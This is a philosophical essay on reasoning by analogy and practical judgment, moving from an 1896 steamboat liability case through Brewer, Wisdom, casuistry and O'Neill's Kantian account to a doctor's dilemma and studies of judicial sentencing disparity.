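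By law, an innkeeper had to repay a guest's stolen money even if he had done nothing wrong, while a railway with sleeping cars had to pay only if the passenger could show negligence. The steamer had something in common with both an inn and a sleeping car.

| | Inn | Steamer | Sleeping car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private room with a lock | Yes | Yes | No |
| Provides for all the traveller's wants | Yes | Yes | No |
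| Carries the traveller somewhere | No | Yes | Yes |
| Modern invention | No | Yes | Yes |
| Owner pays without proof of negligence | Yes | ? | No |

Judge O'Brien, in *Adams v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1896), wrote for a unanimous New York Court of Appeals that the steamer was "a floating inn". He reasoned that the innkeeper's rule exists because guests have to place unusual trust in an innkeeper, and their situation creates a great temptation to rob or cheat them. A passenger who takes a cabin pays for it for the same reasons as a guest at an inn, and runs the same risks. He thought an open berth on a train was different, because a passenger there can't expect the same protection from thieves as someone behind a locked door, and the berth is only an extra comfort on a journey the railway has already sold him. O'Brien added that the company would ordinarily have had to pay if Adams had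 packed the money in a trunk, and he saw no good reason to excuse it because the money was in Adams's clothes.

O'Brien is less convincing when he argues against extending the old rule to sleeping cars because they are a modern convenience. Modernity can't be the relevant difference, since he extends the rule to steamers, which he calls "modern floating palaces."

The company's lawyer could have offered another reason for the innkeeper's rule. When the rule began, a traveller had to stop wherever he was at nightfall and trust whoever kept the inn there. Adams could have taken a train by day, or stayed awake all night to guard his money. If the rule exists to protect people who have nowhere else to sleep, the steamer is more like the sleeping car than an inn.

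Some judges had already been easier on steamboat owners. In *The John Brooks* (1872), the federal district court in Maine required them to take only reasonable precautions against theft from cabins. The court also found the passenger negligent for not using both the lock and the bolt on his door, so his case doesn't match Adams's exactly. On the *R. E. Lee*, a thief took jewellery from a carpet-bag in a cabin while its owners were at supper. Judge Hill held that the boat was not liable because they had kept the jewellery in their own charge, a test under which Adams would also have lost.

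### The rule behind the comparison

The American legal philosopher Scott Brewer thinks that a comparison like O'Brien's can justify its conclusion only if it rests on a rule, which he calls an *analogy-warranting rule* in *Exemplary Reasoning* (1996). The rule connects the features that two cases are known to share with the further feature being inferred. O'Brien's rule might be "Anyone who lets a traveller a private, locked room for the night must make good what thieves take from it." Brewer also requires an *analogy-warranting rationale*, which explains and justifies the rule. O'Brien's rationale is that guests have to trust the owner and are easy to rob.

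Judges seldom have such a rule ready. As Alexander sets out Brewer's account in *Bad Beginnings* (1996), they go through four steps:

1. They are in doubt about which earlier cases the new one resembles.
2. They think of a rule that would sort the earlier cases correctly.
3. They test it against possible rationales, and adjust the rule or the rationales until they fit together.
4. They apply the rule to the new case.

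Thinking of the rule is *abduction*, the kind of reasoning a scientist uses to form a hypothesis that would explain something puzzling. Brewer admits that this takes imaginative insight that nobody can codify. But he denies that this need for insight makes analogy irrational, since the rule must entail the conclusion and some plausible rationale must support how it sorts cases.

The steamboat case shows why O'Brien needs the rationale. The earlier decisions about inns and sleeping cars fit the rule "Anyone who lets a private, locked room must pay", but they also fit "Anyone who gives travellers a bed in a building that stays where it is must pay." The steamboat company has to pay under the first rule but not the second. O'Brien's rationale favours the first, because the fact that a building stays still doesn't tempt anyone to rob its guests.

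Brewer uses *Mills v. Wyman*, a Massachusetts case, to explain how judges distinguish cases in a similar way. A stranger looked after a man's desperately ill son. The father later promised to pay the stranger's expenses, then broke his promise. Some earlier judges had said that a moral obligation was enough to make a promise legally binding. Chief Judge Parker noticed that in all those judges' cases, the person who made the promise had once owed an enforceable debt that the law later cancelled, for example through bankruptcy, whereas the father had never owed one.

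Let *F* mean that a person is morally obliged to keep his promise, *G* that he once owed an enforceable debt, and *H* that his promise is legally binding. The earlier judges had stated the rule

*F* → *H*

and Parker replaced it with

(*F* and *G*) → *H*.

The father has *F* but not *G*, so the narrower rule does not settle whether he has to pay. To conclude that he does not, Parker also had to hold that a moral obligation is not enough by itself. The earlier decisions fitted both rules, so Parker could not determine from them whether *G* mattered.

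If Brewer is right, O'Neill has good reason to say that people need principles to identify which similarities matter. They also need judgment, because somebody has to think of the rule and decide whether its rationale is good.

### Seeing a likeness without a rule

Lawyers compare cases every day without stating a general rule, and Weinreb, a Harvard law professor, thinks they are right to. According to the usual theory, legal reasoning is a pyramid in which each decision follows from a rule and each rule from a higher one. In *Legal Reason*, Weinreb compares actual arguments to a Tinkertoy, a children's construction set, with cases joined by similarities of fact. He accepts that things are alike and unlike in countless ways and that no rule determines how much likeness is enough. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience* (Schauer and Spellman, 2017) describes his view as being that comparing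 examples neither presupposes nor states a general rule. *Legal Reason* attributes the ability to compare cases this way to an innate human capacity to recognise the general in the particular.

Harvard's teaching page *legal reasoning* retells a dispute about chickens. A buyer had ordered birds of two weights and claimed that the contract covered only young ones. Old chickens don't come in the lighter weight, so the lighter birds had to be young, and the buyer inferred that the heavier ones did too. Judge Henry Friendly replied that a seller could fill an order for apples of two sizes with different kinds of apple, even if only one kind came in both sizes. Most people can see from the apple example that the buyer's argument is bad, although few could state the rule of logic it breaks.

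John Wisdom, a Cambridge philosopher influenced by Wittgenstein, argued in lectures at the University of Virginia in 1957 that people must reason from case to case before they can reason in any other way, because applying a general rule and generalising from observations both require them to apply words correctly to particular things. For example, to decide whether a trailer permanently fixed in one place is still a mobile home, they compare it with clear cases of mobile homes.

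This kind of reasoning leads to a decision, not a prediction. Someone who infers from tests on rats that a sweetener is safe for humans may later find out that she was wrong, but no later observation will show whether the trailer was a mobile home. The case used for comparison can also be imaginary. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson compared an unwanted pregnancy to being connected, without consent, to a violinist who will die if disconnected.

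Govier defends Wisdom by looking at what happens when someone adds a rule to an analogy. Without the rule, O'Brien's argument has this form:

1. The inn has features *a*, *b* and *c*.
2. The steamer has features *a*, *b* and *c*.
3. The innkeeper must pay.
4. Therefore, the steamboat company must pay.

If we add the rule "The owner of anything with *a*, *b* and *c* must pay," then the rule and premise 2 prove the conclusion by themselves, and the premises about the inn are unnecessary. Govier concludes that adding the rule destroys the analogy instead of completing it. Brewer answers that O'Brien needed the inn earlier, to find and test the rule. But this implies that at some stage a judge has to compare the cases before having the rule.

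Renford Bambrough, a British philosopher who developed Wisdom's ideas, argued that a rule can't be the fundamental reason for accepting a conclusion about a case it covers. A rule about everyone who lets locked rooms covers steamboat companies, so O'Brien couldn't be sure the rule was true unless he was already sure that steamboat companies were no exception. Using the rule to settle their case would therefore assume the answer. This argument works against a rule that people accept only because of its instances, but O'Brien could defend his rule without mentioning boats, by explaining why people who depend on an owner's protection at night should have a claim on that owner.

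In an article that Govier discusses, W. H. Shaw and L. R. Ashley take a position between Brewer's and Wisdom's. They agree that people often compare cases directly, without a generalisation, but think people need some background theory to fully understand why a likeness is relevant. This seems about right. O'Brien may have seen at once that the steamer was like an inn, but the company's lawyer may have seen at once that it was like a train, and telling him to look again would not have settled the disagreement.

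Schauer and Spellman agree with Weinreb that an analogy begins with a perception of similarity, but they argue that people see different likenesses because this perception depends on their knowledge, training and experience. A judge who has read fifty cases about innkeepers will notice the lock on the cabin door, while a marine engineer may notice the boilers. Trained perception isn't a rule, so their view doesn't prove Brewer right. But because training can be bad, it does give people a reason to distrust a likeness that merely strikes them as obvious.

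### Whether analogy is a separate kind of reasoning

Larry Alexander, an American legal philosopher, thinks that both Brewer and Weinreb are trying to explain something that doesn't exist. In *Bad Beginnings* he argues that a court can justify a decision only by deducing it from an authoritative rule or by showing that it is morally right. Alexander and Sherwin defend much the same view in *Advanced Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, but add practical and empirical reasoning to the moral kind. On this account, either O'Brien took the innkeeper's rule to cover steamers, or he worked out what a steamboat company fairly owes its sleeping passengers and called the result an analogy.

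Alexander accepts that people use examples in moral reasoning. But someone using reflective equilibrium can give up a judgment about a case if it conflicts with a principle she is surer of, whereas a judge reasoning by analogy has to treat earlier decisions as fixed, even the bad ones. The judge also knows earlier cases only through written opinions, and the judges who wrote them chose which facts to mention. O'Brien, for example, thought it mattered that Adams had fastened his windows, so he recorded it.

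Much of O'Brien's opinion reads like ordinary moral reasoning, since he keeps asking whether there is any good reason to relax the old rule. But he took innkeepers' liability as settled and asked who else was in the same position. If he had asked instead whether a company should pay for a theft it could not have prevented, he might well have said no, and by the same reasoning innkeepers should not have had to pay either. Alexander could answer that courts have moral reasons to leave some things settled. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, thinks that neither side has a decisive argument, because defenders of the rule-based and analogy-based accounts can each amend their account to meet the usual objections.

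Alexander's view is more convincing in ethics than in law, because in ethics no earlier case binds anyone. The doctor can decide that the bus driver's doctor was wrong to be so blunt and stop using him as a model.

O'Neill's claim that people need judgment does not depend on who is right in this dispute. Judges need it to find the rule on Brewer's account, to see the likeness on Weinreb's, and to work out what is right on Alexander's. But O'Neill also claims that nobody can apply an example to a new case without a principle, and Weinreb and Wisdom deny this.

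### Reasoning outward from clear cases

Casuistry is a method of settling moral questions by comparing cases. Catholic theologians practised it in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, until Blaise Pascal's attacks helped give the word a bad name. The American ethicist Albert Jonsen and the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They had worked together in the 1970s with a US national commission on research involving human subjects. Its members had very different backgrounds but usually agreed about which particular kinds of experiment were acceptable, though they disagreed much more when they tried to explain why.

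A casuist begins with a *paradigm*, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes it. In medicine, one might be a doctor who tells a healthy man that he is ill in order to sell him an operation. The casuist then orders other cases by how far they are from the paradigm:

- A surgeon hides a mistake from the patient he injured.
- A doctor tells a dying man that he is improving, so that he will sleep.
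- A doctor gives vague answers to a patient who has asked not to hear the details.

The paradigm creates a *presumption*, which is a conclusion that stands unless something about the new case defeats it. The presumption against deceiving patients is very strong for the surgeon but much weaker for the doctor who gives vague answers, because the doctor's case is also close to a different paradigm, in which a doctor rightly does what a patient has clearly asked.

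The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein praises legal analogies because they let people agree without sharing a theory. Alexander illustrates this view with three English cases about lost property. In one, the finder kept banknotes found on a shop floor. In another, gold rings found at the bottom of a pool went to the landowner. The third concerned a brooch found in the window frame of a requisitioned house. On this view, followers of John Rawls and followers of Jeremy Bentham can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings.

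The American bioethicist John Arras, who was sympathetic to casuistry, objected that its paradigms already contain principles. For example, if the doctor who sells the needless operation was wrong because he profited from a patient's fear, the kind lie to the dying man is far from the paradigm, but if he was wrong because he took away a patient's chance to decide about his own life, the lie is close to it. So a casuist can't order the cases without some view of why the paradigm case was wrong, and this view is a principle.

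Jonsen and Toulmin can accept much of this. They think casuists use maxims, but people learn the maxims from cases and are often surer of the cases. This is plausible, since anyone can tell that the dishonest doctor did wrong before having a theory of why. But being sure about the paradigm case does not make anyone sure about cases that are less like it. If two doctors disagree about how closely the lie told out of kindness resembles the paradigm, looking at the paradigm again won't help them until one of them says what made the dishonest doctor's act wrong.

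### Winch on *Billy Budd*

Peter Winch thought that all we can do is look at particular examples and see what we want to say about them. One of his examples comes from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, which is set in 1797, soon after mutinies in the British navy. Claggart, a petty officer, falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting another mutiny. Billy stammers and cannot speak, so he strikes Claggart, who dies. Captain Vere thinks that Billy is innocent before God but that naval law requires his death, and he persuades a court to sentence Billy to hang.

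Winch imagined himself in Vere's place and decided that he could not have condemned Billy. He meant that he would have found it morally impossible, not that he would have lost his nerve. Yet he did not conclude that Vere had acted wrongly, since Vere had considered the same facts seriously and found that he had to condemn Billy. Winch was arguing against *universalizability*, the principle that someone who judges an act right for himself must judge it right for anyone else in relevantly similar circumstances.

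One could reply that Winch and Vere have different characters, so their circumstances are not relevantly similar. Winch thought the principle would then serve no purpose. Making the decision is how Vere discovers what he can and can't do, so he could not have used that knowledge to make it.

If Winch is right, examples give other people even less guidance than O'Neill feared. The doctor might meet a patient exactly like the bus driver and still find that it was not right for her to do what was right for the driver's doctor. O'Neill doesn't try to settle whether Winch is right about universalizability, but points out that Winch himself relies on a weaker form of it. His thoughts about Vere can guide his own conduct only if what he would think right in an imagined case bears on what he should do in a similar real one, so he still has to tell which cases are similar.

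### O'Neill's objections to relying on examples

Simple arithmetic supports O'Neill's complaint that detailed examples seldom match real situations. If an example had ten independent details, and each had an even chance of recurring in a new case, all ten would recur only about once in a thousand cases. But a comparison doesn't require all ten. "An officer must punish a man he thinks innocent" fits more situations than *Billy Budd* because someone has already decided that the stammer and the mutinies can be left out. This makes the comparison easier for the next person, but it may also omit something important, such as Billy's stammer, which greatly affects how one sees the blow.

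Her objection about literature is stronger. A novel settles facts that people in real life would have to argue about. As O'Neill says, no sensible reader of *Crime and Punishment* wonders whether Raskolnikov only wounded the old woman and somebody else killed her. Melville's readers likewise know that Claggart was lying, because the narrator makes it clear. The doctor has no narrator to tell her what her patient meant by "Is it bad?" Melville's narrator does let readers decide whether Vere was in his right mind, and critics still argue about whether he did the right thing. But they all start from the same text, whereas two doctors who leave the same bedside may disagree about what the patient said.

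O'Neill also asks who "we" are when Winch asks what we want to say. Several Wittgensteinians held that people can reason about morality only within shared practices that they can't question. D. Z. Phillips and H. O. Mounce, for example, wrote that we don't decide that lying is bad, because we can't even conceive of the alternative. On this view, people whose practices differ too much are failing to communicate rather than disagreeing, and one can only try to convert the other. O'Neill finds this hard to believe, because people from different traditions do argue about eating animals, about property and about how far to favour their own families. Her example is Victor Crabbe, a character in Anthony Burgess's novels about Malaya at the end of British rule. Crabbe understands and even appreciates the different practices around him, but this doesn't help him resolve his dilemmas.

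The doctor could find herself in Crabbe's position. Suppose the patient's grown-up son asks her to tell him the result and not his father. He explains that in his family the eldest son hears such news first and decides what his parents should know. The doctor and the son can both give examples of people they think behaved well, and neither is being careless. Asking what "we" want to say about the case does not help them.

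### What a Wittgensteinian can answer

The best reply to O'Neill starts from Kant's regress. Suppose the doctor has a principle that a patient's fear is one of the likenesses that matter. She still has to recognise that a man who keeps making jokes is frightened in the way the bus driver was. Eventually she must see the likeness without applying another principle, and reading good novels may teach her to do this better than learning more principles would. O'Neill agrees that literature can matter greatly in moral education. On this reply, the examples were meant to educate, and nobody had to find a real case that matched them.

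The reply can also help where practices differ. O'Neill grants that Wittgenstein required agreement in judgments only so that people could communicate, and left room for them to disagree in their opinions. The doctor can ask the son whether anyone in his family has been through this before, without having to convert him or cite a principle he rejects. He may remember an uncle who guessed the truth anyway and spent his last weeks pretending, for everyone's sake, that he hadn't. If the son comes to see his father's situation as like his uncle's, he may change his mind even though neither he nor the doctor has stated a rule.

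But this doesn't show that looking at examples is *all* we can do. The son may say that his father is nothing like his uncle. The doctor can suggest another case, but sooner or later she will probably give a reason, such as that his father has affairs to put in order. If the next family asks her to keep quiet and she doesn't count the same fact as a reason to tell the patient, she should be ready to explain why. (Some philosophers think the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, so she may have an explanation.) Her reason is a modest principle, which counts in favour of telling patients without always requiring it. She needs this principle to argue with someone who can't see the likeness between the two men, even though she saw it without one.

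## What judgment does and what makes it good or bad

Philosophers use the word "judgment" for two different abilities. A doctor uses one to see that her frightened patient is like the bus driver, and the other to find the right thing to say to him. She can have one without the other.

The American philosopher Charles Larmore gives judgment two tasks, according to Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*. A person needs it to tell whether her situation involves a duty, and again to tell which course of action would best satisfy that duty. O'Neill's 1986 article supports a finer division into four tasks:

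1. noticing that a situation calls for action
2. describing the situation
3. seeing which principles bear on it
4. choosing an act.

### The insurance form

Suppose the patient hands the doctor a form before she can begin. He is going fishing in Norway with his brother in June, and his travel insurer wants a doctor to confirm that he is fit to go.

A hurried doctor might sign the form, because doctors sign such forms every day and nothing about this one looks urgent. But the patient would take her signature to mean that his scan was clear. As O'Neill says, people's lives don't come divided into labelled moral problems, and someone may not realise at first that her situation requires her to do anything. The doctor's first task is to notice that the request isn't routine.

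Next she has to describe what is happening. The patient is asking for a signature, but he may also think he is well and be making plans on that basis. Or he may have guessed the result and hope that if they talk about fishing, she won't tell him.

Different descriptions bring in different principles. If the patient thinks he is well, the principle "do not deceive patients" applies to the form as much as to what the doctor says. If he has guessed that he isn't, she should be more concerned about his fear. Under either description, the insurer is also relying on her signature, so she has a duty to be honest with the insurer too.

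Then she has to act. She could refuse to sign and explain why, put the form aside without comment, or ask the patient what he thinks the scan showed. She lays her pen on the desk and says, "Before we do that, I need to talk to you about your scan."

A doctor can do well at some of these tasks and badly at others. One doctor never notices that the form matters. Another notices, but decides the patient is being difficult. A third understands how frightened the patient is, but speaks to him in words he can't follow. If a hospital says only that all three have poor judgment, it won't know what to teach them.

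People don't always take the tasks in this order. O'Neill points out that principles can help people appraise a situation, since they can ask whether anyone has suffered an injustice or whether what they are about to do will hurt somebody. The doctor may notice the problem with the form only because she habitually asks whether she is misleading anyone. But O'Neill warns against treating a fixed list of such questions as complete, because people would then stop looking for anything that wasn't on it.

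The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner denies that people need a separate ability to apply principles. According to Dunn, Bittner thinks that someone who properly grasps a rule and recognises that the relevant circumstances are present already knows what to do. This is a reasonable account of stopping at a red light, but recognising the circumstances includes noticing and describing them, which is much of what other philosophers mean by judgment. Bittner's view also doesn't explain how the doctor chooses among several honest replies, because she could understand the word "honest" perfectly and still not know which to give.

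### Finding a description

In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant distinguished two ways of connecting a particular thing with a general concept or rule. In *determining* judgment, a person already has the concept and asks whether the thing falls under it. In *reflecting* judgment, she has only the thing and has to find a concept for it. In a 2004 essay, O'Neill gives the example of someone looking at a bird, who makes a determining judgment if she asks whether it is a chaffinch and a reflecting one if she tries to work out what sort of bird it is.

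The doctor makes a determining judgment if she asks whether signing the form would count as deceiving the patient, and a reflecting judgment if she wonders what he is doing by handing it to her. If she asked only about deception, she might answer correctly and never consider that he was afraid.

The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who taught O'Neill in the 1960s, thought modern moral philosophers had overlooked how many true descriptions an act can have. O'Neill retells her best-known example, in which a man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water into a cistern, poisoning the water supply of a villa, poisoning the people who live there and getting rid of a group of war criminals. These descriptions are all true of one act, but some matter morally far more than others. Anscombe complained that it never occurred to Kant that a lie could be relevantly described as anything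 but a lie. She concluded that his test for principles was useless unless he also said which descriptions count.

In 1986, O'Neill answered this problem with Kant's account of reflecting judgment. She accepted that nobody could give an algorithm for finding the right description, but thought people could follow strategies for finding it, two kinds of which she took from Kant.

One approach is to look for coherence. Scientists do this when they assume that nature takes the shortest path. The assumption narrows down the sort of law to look for, though it doesn't establish which law is true. The doctor can likewise look for a description of her patient that fits everything she has seen. "A man who thinks he is well" fits the form and his remark about catching the cancer early again. It fits less well with the four jokes he has made since he sat down, or with his not having looked at the scan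 on the screen.

The other kind is to consider how things look to other people. Kant recommended thinking from the standpoint of everyone else, and O'Neill adds more modest advice, such as listening to other people's reasons and remembering that they may have different information. The doctor has had since this morning to get used to the result, so she may forget how little the patient knows.

O'Neill says that people who follow these strategies have some reason to expect that others, even those who live very differently, will at least understand why they describe a situation as they do. She doesn't claim that the strategies always lead to one description. She also warns against being satisfied with agreement, since people may agree only because they share a culture or an ideology.

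This is good advice, but it is far from a solution. People can make a false description coherent by explaining away whatever doesn't fit, as a jealous husband does when he treats his wife's denials as further proof. Taking someone's standpoint can also serve a bad purpose, and O'Neill herself observes that manipulative people need the same strategies. A swindler has to know how things look to his victim, probably better than the victim's friends do.

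### Rules of moral salience

The American Kant scholar Barbara Herman gives a different account of how people arrive at descriptions. She thinks people must understand what they are proposing to do before they can test it against the Categorical Imperative. This understanding comes from what she calls *rules of moral salience*, which people usually acquire in childhood. The rules alert people to moral danger and may indicate that an act needs a justification, but they don't impose duties. A child who has learned that hitting people hurts them will pause before hitting someone, even if she has no theory of why it is wrong.

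Herman's account explains why the doctor doesn't need to consider every true description of the form, such as its colour or print size. She has learned to notice when someone is about to rely on something false.

O'Neill calls such rules "a sort of moral early warning system" and doubts that they solve Anscombe's problem. She asks where they come from and what justifies them. If they already pick out what matters morally, the Categorical Imperative seems to add little. If they don't, nothing shows that they pick out the right descriptions.

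Upbringing can teach people to notice the wrong things, as medical training did in Thomas Percival's time. This doesn't make Herman wrong about how attention works, because she describes how people come to notice things, and they may later learn to notice better. But having learned it as children isn't enough to justify what they notice.

### Whether the decision rests with perception

Aristotle wrote that in the end the decision rests with perception. Several modern philosophers have developed this idea, including David Wiggins, from whom O'Neill took the phrase "situational appraisal". John McDowell describes moral deliberation as a capacity to read the details of situations. On this view, a person with good judgment sees what matters in a situation and may not need to consult a principle.

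Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, gave the example that influenced these writers most. A woman thinks her son's wife is common and childish, but always behaves perfectly towards her. In time she wonders whether she has been snobbish or jealous. She tries to look at the younger woman fairly, and comes to see her as spontaneous rather than vulgar. Her outward behaviour has not changed, but Murdoch thought she had done something morally important.

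Murdoch's example of the mother-in-law is persuasive about what people owe each other in their thoughts. It also helps explain why someone who knows all the right principles can still treat people badly, since she may never see that a principle applies. The example is less helpful for understanding how to choose an act, because Murdoch stipulated that the mother-in-law was already behaving well.

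O'Neill objected in 1986 that appraising a situation is not the same as deciding what to do about it. A friend of a family may come to see that a burdened member lives almost like a slave, or that a young person's religious conversion was really brainwashing. She still has to decide whether to intervene, even if the realisation is so shocking that nothing seems left to decide. There may be strong reasons not to intervene, and if she does, she can do it in many ways.

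Someone who thinks judgment is a kind of perception could answer that the friend hasn't yet seen the whole situation, and that anyone who saw it fully would also see what to do. This is sometimes true, as when a person sees a toddler walking towards a pond and immediately sees that she must stop him. But the doctor can see that her patient is frightened and that he needs to know, and still not have found the words to tell him. If "seeing" always includes seeing what to do, the view no longer explains how people choose, because choosing is already part of what it means by "seeing".

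### Judgment as enacting principles

O'Neill later concentrated on how people find that sentence. Her articles from 2001 onwards and her collected essays (O'Neill, 2018) start from the difference between knowing, where we try to fit our beliefs to the world, and acting, where we try to change the world. A birdwatcher can examine the bird she is judging, but the doctor can't examine what she is about to say, because she hasn't said it yet.

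In a passage quoted in Dunn's 2023 article, O'Neill explains that practical judgment comes before the act exists, whereas in determining and reflecting judgment a person judges something already there. She concludes that practical judgment is neither of these and calls it *enacting* a principle. To enact "inform patients" is to produce an act that informs this patient.

Many possible acts would inform him, so the problem of breadth remains. She answers that nobody ever acts on one principle at a time. The review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews retells her example of deciding whether to buy margarine. A shopper thinks about what she can afford and what her husband likes to eat, and she also takes for granted that she won't steal the margarine or assault the shopkeeper. None of these considerations settles what she should buy, but together they rule out many options.

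The doctor can narrow her options in the same way. Suppose she can think of twelve ways to respond to the form. Three would deceive the patient, and another four would send him home without knowing that the cancer is back. Of the remaining five, one uses words he wouldn't understand and two would make him feel foolish for having planned a holiday, which leaves two.

In general, if *A*₁ is the set of available acts that satisfy one principle, *A*₂ the set that satisfy another, and so on, she has to choose from

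*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ,

the acts that belong to every set. Each new principle either removes acts from this group or leaves it as it was. If several acts remain, the doctor can often pick one without going wrong. If none remains, her principles conflict, and narrowing them by specification won't produce an act that satisfies them all.

Practical judgment is better understood as meeting many requirements at once than as applying a single vague principle. This also makes it look more like other skilled work. An architect has to take account of the client, the budget, the building regulations and the slope of the site, and we do not usually think her design is arbitrary because no single requirement determined it. O'Neill says that technical and ethical judgment both depend on bringing many considerations to bear, including practical constraints.

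But principles only remove options from the doctor's list, and she has to think of the options herself. A less imaginative doctor might have thought only of signing the form or refusing to sign it. She also has to understand the patient to know which replies would make him feel foolish, so she can't choose well unless she has appraised the situation well.

### How far O'Neill moved

In 1986, O'Neill thought that coming to see a case in a particular way might be the most important part of moral deliberation, and she said that all practical reasoning needs strategies for reflecting judgment. By 2018 she thought that "a focus on reflective judging will not reveal whether or how practical judging works" (quoted in Dunn). She now saw reading a situation as a spectator's activity, which might produce moral connoisseurs but did not tell anyone how to act. She had already made this complaint about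 Winch and his colleagues in 1986, when she was borrowing from Wiggins, but in the later book she made it about Wiggins himself and McDowell.

O'Neill contradicted herself less than this may suggest. She had always held that an appraisal is not a decision, and in the 2004 essay she still agreed with Herman that Kantians need an account of how people judge the nature of cases. But she had earlier treated appraisal as half of practical judgment, and now she treated it as something people do before practical judgment starts. If the doctor signs the form because she hasn't noticed what it means, it is odd to say that her practical judgment was never at fault.

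The American philosopher Samuel Fleischacker reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He welcomed the point about holding several principles at once but rejected the new account of judgment. One of his objections concerns a passage O'Neill relies on, where Kant uses the word *Ausübung*, which she translates as "enactment", rather than *Anwendung*, "application". Fleischacker replies that the two words are not clearly distinct, and that Kant never indicates that carrying out the Categorical Imperative is anything other than applying a rule to an instance. He accepts that O'Neill may still be right about judgment, but says she doesn't explain how enacting a principle differs from applying it.

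Fleischacker's larger objection is that O'Neill has misunderstood the people she calls spectators. Besides looking at the situation as it is, they imagine their own possible acts as part of it and consider how each would turn out. Fleischacker adapts Murdoch's example to a father-in-law who wants to treat his son's wife with real respect. He imagines different ways of inviting her to lunch and, for each, asks himself whether a man who said that would seem respectful or condescending. He takes a spectator's position in order to decide what to do.

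The doctor can do the same thing. She imagines saying "I'm afraid I can't sign this" and pictures the patient apologising and reaching for his coat, so she tries another sentence. This seems to be how people often prepare for a difficult conversation, and O'Neill's account has no obvious place for it. The risk is that someone who keeps asking how she will come across may choose the words that make her look kind. Fleischacker partly guards against this by also asking what the other person is like.

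### Particular acts before they exist

Recent work on Kant gives Fleischacker some support. Dunn points out that Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, describes practical judgment as subsuming "an action possible to me in the sensible world" under a practical law. So Kant allowed that a law can be applied to an act nobody has yet performed. Dunn argues that a particular can be "given" to judgment without existing, as long as the person represents it to herself. On his reading, practical judgment is a form of determining judgment, but it also involves reflection, because the person has to compare the possible act with the principle.

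In his 2026 article, Dunn argues that practical judgment takes a person from an act-type (a general kind of action) to an act-token (a particular act), and he criticises O'Neill and Herman for saying too little about this step. The step matters morally because someone may sincerely resolve never to lie and then falter when she finds out what that requires, such as telling her mother that she doesn't like a sweater. Dunn also rejects the complaint that Kantian ethics is rigid, since one act-type usually allows many act-tokens.

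Dunn also thinks people usually start with a possible act and then work out the principle behind it. The doctor considers putting the form in a drawer. She asks what principle she would be acting on, finds that it is something like "put off unwelcome news by changing the subject", and decides against it.

O'Neill would reply that the doctor has no act-token to consider. No particular act exists until she performs it, and afterwards it is too late to choose it. O'Neill seems to be right, for a reason that goes back to her original argument. Whatever the doctor has in mind is a description or a mental picture, and more than one possible act would fit it. If she plans to say "It's come back" quietly, her plan is still an act-type, though a very narrow one, because she could say those words quietly in countless ways.

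But this also counts against O'Neill's claim that applying principles has no part in practical judgment. The doctor can apply the principle against deception to the narrow type of act and find no violation. Then she starts to speak, sees the patient's face, and slows down. She had not planned to slow down at that word. So she chooses part of the act while performing it, and both O'Neill and Dunn say little about this.

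### Telling judgment from preference

Suppose it is late on a Friday, and the doctor, who hates giving bad news, thinks this patient isn't ready to hear any. She might be right, since some patients aren't. But she also wants to go home. If she says she used her judgment, how can anyone tell that she didn't just do what she preferred?

In *Rationality and Judgment*, Siegel (2002) raises a general form of this worry against Trudy Govier and Harold Brown, who had defended an account of rationality based on judgment instead of rules. Siegel objects that they have no way to distinguish rational judgments from irrational ones, and that they can't avoid relying on rules in the end.

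One way to answer him is to ask for reasons that other people can follow. A person who prefers tea to coffee doesn't have to explain why, but the doctor should be able to say what made her think the patient wasn't ready. If she says "He asked me not to tell him until his brother arrived", a colleague can understand and check her reason. "I just felt it" may also be true, and an experienced doctor's feelings are often useful evidence, but it gives her colleague little to check. This test is weak because intelligent people are good at finding reasons for what they already want to do, so an articulate doctor may pass it every time.

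Looking at more than one case makes this kind of self-deception easier to detect. If a doctor finds that she often judges patients unready on Friday afternoons but hardly ever on Tuesday mornings, the patients are probably not the reason. She can also ask whether she would have waited if this man had been rude to her, or if he had been a friend. But someone can pass this test and still be wrong, as Percival's followers would have been if they had consistently deceived dying patients.

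Experience can correct some of these mistakes. If the doctor telephones patients a week later and asks what they remember, she will learn whether they understood her. She may find that those she thought unready had known for days. Philosophers who compare judgment with estimating have this kind of correction in mind. Hamm's *Can Moral Judgment Be Taught?* describes someone without a ruler who guesses that a desk is thirty-two inches wide. The desk is actually thirty inches wide, but his guess is intelligent because he draws on his experience of inches and because a ruler can show how close he came.

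A telephone call is only partly like the ruler. By calling, the doctor can confirm that the patient understood the news, but not that understanding it that day was worth the hard weekend that followed. To decide that, the doctor has to appeal to reasons again.

Siegel is partly right, because criticising a judgment requires a standard, and people can usually state part of that standard as a principle. But it doesn't follow that the doctor reached her judgment by applying the principle, or that a colleague could have worked out what to do from the principle alone. These tests are much better at exposing bad judgment than at proving that a judgment was good.

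### Judges who sentence the same offender

If trained people judge the same case very differently, at least some of them may be responding to something other than the case. Researchers have studied such disagreement most closely among judges. Horan's *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* describes a 1974 study in which fifty judges set sentences for identical hypothetical cases. Their sentences for the same heroin dealer ranged from one to ten years. In 1977, William Austin and Thomas Williams gave 47 judges the same five cases and also found large differences in their sentences.

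Judges in studies like these read short descriptions of imaginary crimes, and their answers affected no one. A busy judge might have given each case a minute's thought. The criminologist Andrzej Uhl calls such answers "cheap talk", according to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology.

*Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoided this problem by analysing the sentences that 232 candidates gave in an examination for future judges in Poland. Each candidate received the same court file of more than a hundred pages, had 390 minutes to decide on a sentence, and had to justify it at length. The result affected their careers, so they had good reason to take care. They were all early in their careers, so differences in experience can't explain much of the variation.

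They still disagreed widely. The Cambridge Institute of Criminology reports that 54% of the candidates gave the offender a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% a prison sentence that he would have to serve and 5% a fine. From these figures, the chance that two candidates picked at random would choose the same type of punishment is about

0.54² + 0.30² + 0.09² + 0.05² ≈ 0.39.

So they would disagree about the type of punishment roughly six times in ten. Those who agreed on prison chose terms from a few months to several years.

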